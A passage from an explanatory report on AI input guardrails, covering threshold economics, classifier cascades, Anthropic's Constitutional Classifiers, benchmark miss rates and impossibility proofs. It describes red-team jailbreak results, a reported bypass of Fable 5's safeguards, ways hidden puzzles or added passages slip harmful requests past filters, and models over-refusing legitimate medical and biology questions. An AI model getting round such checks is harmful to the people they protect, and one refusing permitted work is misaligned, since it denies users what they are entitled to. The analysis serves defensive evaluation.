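The table uses the same 1,000 requests, of which 50 are bad, and adds a third, very low threshold. Each wrongly blocked request costs $5, perhaps because the customer calls the bank instead.

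| Threshold | Misses | False positives | Cost at $100 per miss | Cost at $1,000 per miss | Cost at $10,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 19 | $595 | $5,095 | $50,095 |
| Medium | 2 | 95 | $675 | $2,475 | $20,475 |
| Low | 1 | 380 | $2,000 | $2,900 | $11,900 |

Each threshold has the lowest total in one of the three cost columns. The classifier is the same in all three, so its error rates alone don't determine which threshold is best. A bank might use the high threshold for questions about opening hours and the low one for requests to move money.

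Lowering the threshold from high to medium prevents 3 misses and adds 76 false positives. The change is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 25 times as much as a false positive. If a false positive costs $5, a miss must cost at least $127. If the bank replaces its refusals with a helpful fallback and the cost of a false positive falls to $1, that figure drops to about $25, which makes the stricter threshold easier to justify.

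The harm per miss is the hardest number to estimate because it is an average, and a few disasters may account for most of it. If the worst outcome is a weapon that kills many people, almost any estimate justifies a very low threshold, and the practical limit is how many blocks users will tolerate. The formula is more informative for ordinary services, where an organisation can look up what past complaints and leaks have cost. A threshold based on even a rough estimate is better than the vendor's default, which reflects the consequences of errors in somebody else's service.

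### A cheap check followed by a costly one

A cascade runs a check that uses little compute on every request, and a more accurate check that uses more compute only on the requests the first one flags. Because a flag from the first check leads to the second check rather than a refusal, the first can flag requests on weak evidence without frustrating users with many needless refusals.

Suppose the cheap check catches 95% of bad requests and also flags 8% of good ones. The costly check then confirms 90% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the false ones. For 1,000 bad requests and 100,000 good ones, the result is:

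| | Bad requests | Good requests |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the system | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Reach the costly check | 950 | 8,000 |
| End in a block | 855 | 400 |

The cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the bad requests and blocks 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% of the good ones. The costly check runs on only 8,950 of the 101,000 requests, or about 9%. If the cheap check costs a twentieth as much per request, the cascade costs about 14% as much as running the costly check on every request.

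The cascade also misses 145 bad requests, while the first check alone would have missed only 50. It therefore lets through 95 more bad requests but avoids blocking 7,600 good ones. By the formula above, this is worthwhile if missing a bad request does less than 80 times as much harm as blocking a good one (7,600 ÷ 95). If a miss does more harm than that, the organisation would do better to block everything the first check flags, or to lower the second check's threshold so that it confirms more flags.

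Multiplying the percentages works only if the organisation measures the second check's catch rate on requests that the first check has already flagged. A vendor's catch rate for all bad requests may be quite different, because the two checks may tend to miss the same requests. Improving the second check cannot catch the 50 bad requests that never reached it.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

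Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented guardrails in commercial use. The company built them to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is and isn't acceptable. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

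Claude then used the constitution to generate many synthetic requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic translated some of them into other languages and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. It also added harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false positives. It used all this material to train an input classifier, which judged requests, and an output classifier, which judged answers. With synthetic data, the company didn't have to wait for real people to ask about weapons, and it could generate new examples whenever the rules changed.

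In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

Anthropic also paid people to try to break the system, a practice known as red-teaming. In the first round, 183 participants spent over 3,000 hours on an early prototype. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so this result is only weak evidence of how well a usable version would resist attack.

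A public demonstration in February 2025 tested an improved version. The 339 participants spent a combined 3,700 hours or so on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. No one got past all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have the harder task of testing the instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after the first successful attack.

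### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing showed that some harmful exchanges got past both classifiers because neither the request nor the answer looked harmful by itself. The output classifier didn't have the question, and some answers can't be judged without it. "Two tablets every four hours", for example, is good advice for one medicine and dangerous for another. A request may also become recognisable as harmful only once the model starts to answer it, after the input classifier has finished its work.

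Cunningham and colleagues therefore addressed the weakness of Anthropic's input guardrail by replacing the pair with an "exchange classifier". It first judges the request, as an input guardrail does, and then reads the answer alongside the request as the model writes it. The answer stops as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

The researchers gave their usual input classifier the answer as well as the question, which required no new training method. This classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so some of the improvement may come from its size. It also increased the compute required by half.

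To reduce compute, the researchers built a cascade of two classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 units for the first stage and 0.10 for the second, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. Further savings had to come from that stage, which examined every exchange, so the researchers replaced its classifier with a probe.

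In the final version, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then averages their scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, more so than two classifiers do.

The table shows the paper's results for its own version of the 2025 design and the three newer systems. An attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and the researchers scored each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

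| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in extra compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version, so compute is hardly a reason to leave the check out.

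The new refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% of real traffic refused by the researchers' own version of the 2025 design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% it reported in 2025. Developers can make a guardrail look stricter or more lenient by moving its threshold, so the right way to compare guardrails is to set them to the same refusal rate. The researchers did this when they compared the 2025 design with the exchange classifier, setting both to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

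The researchers measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a "shadow deployment", in which the system scored a month of real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but didn't act on its scores. At that rate, a service with 10,000 requests a day would refuse about five. But these classifiers cover only a narrow and rare subject, so a company that wants to block all investment advice should expect many more refusals.

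The evidence on security is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack and no universal jailbreak. At the 2025 design's rate, their 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk attacks, but the difference could partly be luck. The comparison is also inexact because the systems protected different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. Paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

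Attackers who get through may also receive worse answers. One attack on the older design reduced a Claude model's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The difference worries the researchers because it suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

### Fable 5's safety margin

In June 2026, Anthropic used much broader classifiers for Fable 5, which is far better at hacking and biology than the models that the earlier classifiers protected. The new classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% above, because a session may contain many requests and the new classifiers covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. But users noticed the difference, including a reporter for Understanding AI who asked "What is protein?" and was switched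 to the weaker model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose, so that a harmful request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic accepted these mistaken blocks because it judged that each harmful request it missed would do enormous harm, and because sending blocked requests to another model made each block less disruptive. The company says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers.

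The rules for cybersecurity, which Anthropic published in July, show where the margin falls. They divide requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to try to break into its systems. The classifiers should block these too, for now.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding software flaws that other widely available tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
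- Benign uses, such as debugging or installing security updates. Any blocks here are probably false positives.

In the same month as the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

Better rules can help a classifier block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company spent several weeks rewriting the constitution for its biology classifier, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks, in which a request goes to a weaker model, fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results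 or symptoms now usually reach Fable 5, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't report what share the classifier missed before and after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% drop comes from more accurate classification and how much from greater leniency.

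*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released its next models in September, it said some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The system card for one of these models, Fable 5.1, is Anthropic's technical report on the model's abilities and risks, and it still describes a wide safety margin. Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

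Some false positives will remain however good the classifier becomes, because the deciding fact isn't always in the text. A penetration tester and a criminal may type the same request, but only the tester has the system owner's permission. Anthropic deals with this outside the conversation. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks Fable's strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biomedicine. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

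The bank in the earlier example can establish who is asking more easily by requiring the customer to log in. If it also gives the chatbot access only to her accounts, her ex-husband's balance stays private even when every check on her message fails.

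## How often do input guardrails fail, and could one be perfect?

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, guardrails missed from under 2% to all of the requests they should have stopped. Much of this variation comes from differences between the tests, since the same guardrail can do well on one set of requests and badly on another. An organisation therefore can't assume that a vendor's reported miss rate will hold for its own users. When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate guardrail stops more innocent requests than harmful ones. Computer scientists have proved that, for some policies, every guardrail will make mistakes.

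### One guardrail, several miss rates

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the startup Astroware AI, gives some of the better figures. It describes a small open classifier that checks only the user's request. On average across seven public benchmarks, the classifier missed 9.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. A larger version wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless requests.

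The miss rate of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, depends heavily on the test. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that it missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a test that plants instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Its false positive rate was about the same on both. Meta built the classifier to recognise harmful content, and a planted instruction to forward an email does not look harmful.

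A guardrail's miss rate also depends on how a request is worded. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 existing guardrails, in 13 language settings, on requests that break rules taken from AI regulations and policy documents. Some requests broke a rule openly, while others had the same purpose but read like professional or bureaucratic enquiries, such as a question for a policy review. Llama Guard 3 missed 66% of the open requests and 97% of the professional ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy, missed 6% and 28%. It did much better partly because the researchers gave it the relevant rule with each request.

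| Guardrail | Test | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard (small version) | Seven public benchmarks | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Curated violations | 15% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Planted instructions | 46% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Regulatory rules, plain wording | 66% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Regulatory rules, professional wording | 97% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Regulatory rules, plain wording | 6% | 27% |
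| gpt-oss-safeguard | Regulatory rules, professional wording | 28% | 0% |

Many of the regulatory rules cover matters that Llama Guard 3 wasn't built to detect, so the 97% doesn't mean that it lets through nearly every dangerous request. But a company that uses a general classifier to enforce its own rules, on investment advice for example, is in the same position as these researchers, because the classifier wasn't trained on those rules.

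The benchmarks contain errors too. Astroware reviewed HaloGuard's apparent misses and concluded that most were harmless requests with the wrong label. Astroware, as the vendor, has an interest in that conclusion, but independent evidence also suggests that labels are uncertain. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of their test cases, the answers matched the official labels 81.6% of the time. A difference of two or three points between guardrails on such a test may therefore be due more to the labels than to how well the guardrails work.

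A small test can also make a guardrail look perfect. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens plans for genetic experiments and refused none of the 288 legitimate plans in a test. The paper calculates that the true rate of wrongful refusals, or false positives, could still be as high as 1.03%, at the 95% confidence level. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit. To show that a false positive rate is below 0.05%, an organisation would therefore need to test about 6,000 harmless requests without a false positive. Those requests would also have to resemble real traffic, whereas the 288 plans were variations on fixed templates.

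### Finance, law and computer code

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, compared 19 guardrails in eight fields. They collected more than 150 policy documents, such as codes of conduct and guidance from regulators, and used language models to write requests that broke the rules. They then wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each one. These are the miss rates of four of the guardrails in four of the fields:

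| Guardrail | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 14% | 26% | 45% | 10% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 47% | 67% | 63% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51% | 51% | 93% | 30% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98% |

All four did best in cybersecurity, perhaps because a request for malware is more obviously suspicious than a request for biased or insecure code, which can look like ordinary programming. A bank that chose Llama Guard 3 because of its cybersecurity result would still miss half of the violations in finance. Microsoft's filter missed all of them.

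Most of the guardrails erred towards letting requests through. In the social media tests, for example, 70% of the requests they flagged were violations, but they caught only 48% of all violations. Newer versions covered more kinds of risk but didn't improve on all of them. Across four generations of Llama Guard, the average score on Instagram's rules doubled, while the score for hate speech peaked in the third generation.

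Those scores are F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of harmful requests caught. F1 is common in this literature and can mislead. Kang and colleagues report that the smallest Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the larger version (0.485 against 0.423), and take this as a sign that bigger guardrails aren't always better. But when Zhao and colleagues tested the small model, it flagged 46% of plainly harmful requests and 46% of harmless ones, which is no better than flagging requests at random. On a test where half the requests are harmful, randomly flagging 46% of them all gives an F1 of 0.48. Buyers should therefore ask for the miss rate and the false positive rate separately.

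Guardrails miss many more harmful requests under deliberate attack, and Kang and colleagues found that even the most advanced ones remained vulnerable.

### Alarming words and harmless documents

Input guardrails can wrongly flag innocent legal questions, since a person who asks whether something is a crime has to mention it. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) tested guardrails on Chinese questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms breaks a particular article of the criminal code. Before any training on such questions, one model flagged 85 of 238 innocent ones (35.7%), and another flagged 215 (90.3%).

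After training, the first model wrongly flagged only 1 of the 238 questions that were not violations (0.42%) and missed 6 of the 369 that were (1.6%), for a total of 7 mistakes on 607 questions. These are strong results, but the training and test questions came from the same collection. On a broader Chinese safety test, the specialised model's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.8%. Chen recovered the loss by mixing general examples back into the training. Organisations that train their own classifiers should probably do the same.

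The number of false alarms can also depend on when the system runs the check. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails for robots on safe tasks. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.68% of them when it checked at the perception stage, and on 18.39% when it checked the robot's plan. The paper suggests that a detailed plan contains verbs that look risky out of context. A plan to make soup, for instance, might include "cut" and "heat".

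Extra text can also make a guardrail less likely to flag a question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on the same questions twice, once with the question alone and once with passages from Wikipedia added, as a document retrieval system might do. The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts on safe questions. Two thirds of these changes were corrections from unsafe to safe, so the guardrails raised fewer false alarms overall.

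On harmful questions, the harmless passages changed about 11% of verdicts, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The passages seem to have made the whole input look safe. Llama Guard 4 was affected most. It changed 24% of its verdicts, nine in ten of them from right to wrong, so its miss rate must have risen by about 19 percentage points.

A single passage was enough to cause much of the instability. When the researchers told the guardrails to ignore the documents, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse in four of the five guardrails. A simpler precaution is to check the user's question before adding any documents and to screen the documents separately.

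### Writing the policy more precisely

Some errors come from the policy rather than the model that applies it. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared one-sentence rules with versions that added examples and counterexamples. For instance, a rule against permanently deleting data leaves it unclear whether moving a file to the trash counts, which a counterexample settles.

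All 23 models in the comparison caught more hazardous actions with the fuller rules than with the short ones, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. One model, Jev 1.14, missed 1.8% of hazardous actions with the fuller rules, down from 10.7%. It also interrupted only 12 of 252 harmless actions (4.8%), down from 77 (30.6%). Changing the threshold alone couldn't have reduced both kinds of mistake.

Three of the stronger models did about as well when the boundaries were written in ordinary prose, so the extra information probably mattered more than the format. The improvement also held in new scenarios, where Jev's needless interruptions fell from 15 to 4 out of 60.

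The test covered the actions of coding agents, not users' questions, and AI models wrote and labelled the cases. Beno's company sells a product that uses such rules. Still, rewriting a policy takes little work, and an organisation can test the new wording on its own past requests. A bank whose policy forbids "financial advice" could start by listing twenty questions its staff may answer and twenty they may not.

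### Languages other than English

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) used questions from 155 experts, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, in six African countries to build a test. They generated conversations between users and AI assistants from these questions, then translated the conversations and matching policies into ten African languages. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 97 in English. Its score fell to 85 when the conversation was in an African language and the policy in English, and to 78 when both were in the African language. The larger version scored 95, 81 and 52 in the same three settings.

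Another guardrail, DynaGuard, did better with a translated policy (75) than with an English one (68), so keeping the policy in English is not always the better choice for an organisation with African users. The violations in these conversations were in the assistant's replies, so the test is only indirect evidence about input guardrails. Machine translation may also account for part of the drop, although the researchers discarded the worst translations.

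False alarms can depend on language too. An early version of HaloGuard classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Its developers had translated only the harmful training examples, so the classifier had learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. They fixed this by also translating harmless examples into 46 languages.

English isn't always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial models and found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. A multilingual testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English. Both studies examined the models'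 own answers, not separate guardrails. The gap evidently varies between systems, so an organisation has to test each language its users write in.

### Doctors, biologists and security staff

Claude Fable 5's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic, but the rate varies widely by subject. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found much higher refusal rates on medical questions. The model refused 17.4% of MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20% of a set about published research, and 99.4% of a test of rare diseases (1,115 of 1,122 cases).

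These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because medical questions are a small part of all traffic. But a hospital would care about the rate for its own doctors, who might find the model nearly useless for rare diseases. The tests date from July 2026, before Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, so the results may not apply to the new version.

Most of the refused exam questions were not unusually hard. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, the three other models in the study all got 215 right. Its exam refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as how antibodies or drug receptors work. Among the rare-disease cases, the model refused nearly all those involving inherited metabolic disorders in children but answered many about autoimmune diseases in adults. The researchers couldn't fully explain this pattern. Rewording the request in neutral terms got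 the model to answer only 9.3% of the refused cases.

The fallback to a weaker model, meant to soften these blocks, didn't appear in this study. The researchers used Anthropic's developer interface, which listed Fable 5 as the responding model in all 1,945 refusals. Many of the responses were empty. An organisation that builds a service on such an interface should check what its users will receive after a block, since the AI developer's own app may behave differently.

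In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters block hazardous biology tasks and allow routine ones. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. One routine task is a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which an antivenom developer might want. One hazardous task is a request for help producing a protein that can be identified as toxic only from the attached file.

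The 16 combinations of model and agent software each refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model had processed the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%.

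The comparison is a hard test for the filters, because the researchers chose routine tasks that use alarming words and kept such words out of the hazardous tasks. Some developers may also want to refuse some of the routine tasks, since the work could have dangerous uses. But malicious users can also avoid alarming words, and honest virologists have no reason to, so a filter that reacts mainly to vocabulary puts most of the burden on honest specialists.

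Security staff have the same problem, as Anthropic's deliberate blocks on penetration testing show.

The harm from a wrongful block depends partly on whether the user can switch to another product. The other models answered the medical questions that Fable 5 refused, so a doctor could have switched in a minute. The provider then loses a customer without having kept the information from anyone. An employee who can use only the company's approved assistant may lose an afternoon of work, or paste confidential data into an unapproved assistant.

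### When harmful requests are rare

Benchmarks usually contain about as many harmful requests as harmless ones. In real traffic, harmful requests may be one in a thousand, so a larger share of the requests a guardrail flags will be false alarms. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its guardrail misses 10% of the harmful ones. The table compares two false positive rates.

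| | 1% false positives | 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful requests let through | 100 | 100 |
| Good requests stopped | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Precision | 8% | 64% |

Precision is the share of stopped requests that are harmful. With 1% false positives, it is 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990), or about 8%, so the guardrail stops 11 harmless requests for every harmful one. On a benchmark where half the requests are harmful, the same guardrail would have a precision of 99%. HaloGuard's average error rates, which are good by public benchmark standards, would give a precision of about 2% on this traffic.

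Reducing the false positive rate to 0.05%, roughly the refusal rate of Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers, raises precision to 64%. The organisation needs a better guardrail to do this, because raising the threshold alone would let more harmful requests through.

Low precision matters most when a flag has serious consequences. If the user only gets a clarifying question, 9,990 false alarms in a million requests are tolerable, but if the system suspends the user's account, about eleven in twelve suspensions will be unjust. Having a person review every flag isn't an easy remedy either, because the same proportion would be false alarms.

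The 100 missed requests are even harder to find because they are scattered among the 989,110 that the guardrail let through, about one in 9,900. If staff read a random sample of 1,000, they have only about a 10% chance of finding one or more. An organisation therefore can't estimate its miss rate from a modest sample of ordinary traffic, and has to test the guardrail on requests it already knows to be harmful, such as past incidents or examples its staff have written.

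### Two filters that miss the same requests

A second filter might catch what the first one misses. If each filter misses 10% of harmful requests, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% will get past both. This is correct only if the filters' errors are independent. The general formula is:

combined miss rate = first filter's miss rate × share of those misses that the second filter also misses

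| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Combined miss rate | Let through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1% | 10 |
| 50% | 5% | 50 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 10% | 100 |

If two filters miss exactly the same requests, the second one adds nothing. Some overlap is likely, because developers often train their classifiers on similar public data, and a request that is hard for one classifier to recognise is often hard for another. Even the human testers and the classifier in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tended to miss the same commands.

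Two filters should miss fewer of the same requests if they use different information. A second text classifier from the same family is therefore a poor choice, but a probe on the model's activations or a check on the user's identity may detect something that the first filter can't. An organisation can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same known harmful requests and counting those that get past both. It can't calculate this number from the vendors' separate miss rates.

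A second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of good requests and the system stops anything that either one flags, the combined false positive rate is between 1% and 2%. If the filters' errors are independent, the second filter stops 90 more harmful requests and 9,890 more good ones in the traffic above. It is therefore worth adding only if missing one harmful request does more harm than wrongly blocking about 110 good ones.

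False positives also add up when a system checks many narrow rules. With the short rules in Beno's study, Jev's false positive rate was only about 2.5% per rule. But the system checked 23 rules for each action, and it wrongly flagged 30.6% of the harmless actions under at least one of them.

### The proof that some policies have no perfect guard

Better training can reduce all of these error rates. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved that whether it could ever bring them to zero depends on the policy. Their "guard" is any computer program that receives a prompt and a model's output and decides whether to block the output. An exact guard blocks everything the policy forbids and nothing else.

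The theorem concerns a model that can produce any finite string of text. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine in finite time whether the policy forbids any given string.

One direction of the proof is easy, because if the algorithm exists, the guard can run it on each output. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, for example, because a program can search the text for each phrase. A perfect guard for that policy is possible, but "perfect" only means that it enforces the policy as written. If "kill" is on the list, the guard will still stop the customer who wants to kill a frozen app.

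For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact guard. To find out whether the policy forbids a string, they can search through the model's prompts and random choices for a combination that produces it. The search eventually succeeds because the model can produce every string. They then give the prompt and the string to the guard, whose verdict is the answer. An exact guard would therefore provide an algorithm for deciding whether the policy forbids a string, so if no such algorithm exists, no exact guard can exist.

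A ban on harmful programs is a policy with no such algorithm. Suppose that a company's assistant writes software, and the policy forbids any program that would ever delete customer records. Imagine a perfect guard for this policy, and take any program P. Now write a new program that does two things:

1. It simulates P, without letting P touch any real files.
2. If P finishes, it deletes the customer records.

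The new program deletes the records only if P eventually finishes, so the guard must block it if P finishes and pass it if P runs forever. Anyone could then learn whether P finishes by reading the guard's verdict, and the same trick would work for every other program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs (the undecidability of the halting problem), so the perfect guard is impossible.

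Running P for a while doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still running after a year may finish the next day. If P is searching for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, the guard would have to determine whether the conjecture is true. The limit also applies to a more intelligent guard, since a language model is a computer program too, and to an input guardrail, which is a guard that ignores the output.

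For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, its developers could in principle list them as exceptions and make the guard exact, which the theorem rules out. A guard can still block every forbidden output, but it must then also block infinitely many permitted ones. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics follows from classical theorems. Their contribution is to work out what those theorems do and don't imply for guardrails.

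### What the proof leaves open

Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare, because the proof concerns the number of possible strings, not how often each one occurs. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy, any stable pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks no more than that share of outputs. For example, if a finite list of outputs covers 99.99% of what the model produces, a guard that passes only the permitted outputs on the list wrongly blocks at most 0.01%.

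No single algorithm can work out, for every list of outputs, which ones are permitted, but people can do this for a short list. A service that sends only replies its staff have approved in advance has a guard of this kind, but it can answer very few questions.

The theorem also assumes that the model can produce strings of any length. Real systems have a maximum length, so their possible outputs are finite, and an exact guard for a finite set always exists in principle. It could be an enormous table with the right verdict for each output. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a perfect guard for a particular chatbot is impossible, although knowing that such a table exists doesn't help anyone build it.

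In the example of the deleted records, the company can more simply let the program run and stop it if it tries to delete anything. The paper proves that such a monitor can be exact if it sees every action and can block it in time. It is routine to refuse a program permission to delete records, even though it is impossible in general to predict from a program's text what it will do.

The proof means that a policy or contract's promise that a system will "never" produce harmful advice can't be kept exactly by inspecting text if "harmful" depends on what the text means or does. Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerable error rate instead, and the kinds of use and adversary for which it should hold. The adversary matters because a low average error rate offers little protection against someone who looks for cases the system gets wrong.

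### Filters that are faster than the model

In the November proof, the guard has unlimited time, but real input guardrails have to be quick. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof relies on cryptographic puzzles called time-lock puzzles. They are quick to create, but solving one takes a long series of calculations that nobody can shorten, even with many computers in parallel. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

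The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers believe this but haven't proved it.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter's designers can send prompts to the model and study its answers, but the filter can't see the model's internal workings.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
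- The model behaves in the required way. The researchers construct a special model that recovers and solves hidden puzzles, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived.

The last assumption most limits the result's practical importance. Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist, but they don't show that the model behind a bank's chatbot is one of them. For a bank that buys its model from an established developer, an ordinary miss rate of 10% is a much larger problem than hidden puzzles. The result is more relevant to an organisation that downloads a model from a source it doesn't trust, because somebody could have trained it to respond to concealed instructions. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result in which the attacker and the model share a secret key, which lets the attacker get past slower filters as well.

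The researchers reply that contrived weaknesses have been exploited before. They cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which a thief stole over $60 million by using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a good reason to keep studying such flaws, though it doesn't make this one likely.

When the model behaves this way, a quick filter could do no better than guess on these prompts. This result is stronger in one respect than the November theorem, under which a guard could still make very few mistakes in ordinary use.

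Most commercial guardrails fit the second assumption, since organisations choose small, fast filters to save money and time. The third assumption, that the filter has no access to the model's activations, doesn't hold for a probe, which reads them. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a probe would succeed.

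## Why can an acceptable question still get a wrong answer?

An input guardrail runs before the model writes its answer, so it can't catch errors in that answer. During the public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, the guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts that the team counted. But in the team's latest published assessment, about one answer in ten was inaccurate.

### From prototype to launch

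GOV.UK Chat uses the guidance on the government's website, GOV.UK, to answer questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services. The team that runs the website built it, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) traces it to a July 2023 prototype. Nearly 70% of early users found the prototype useful, but the tests also showed weaknesses in accuracy and safety.

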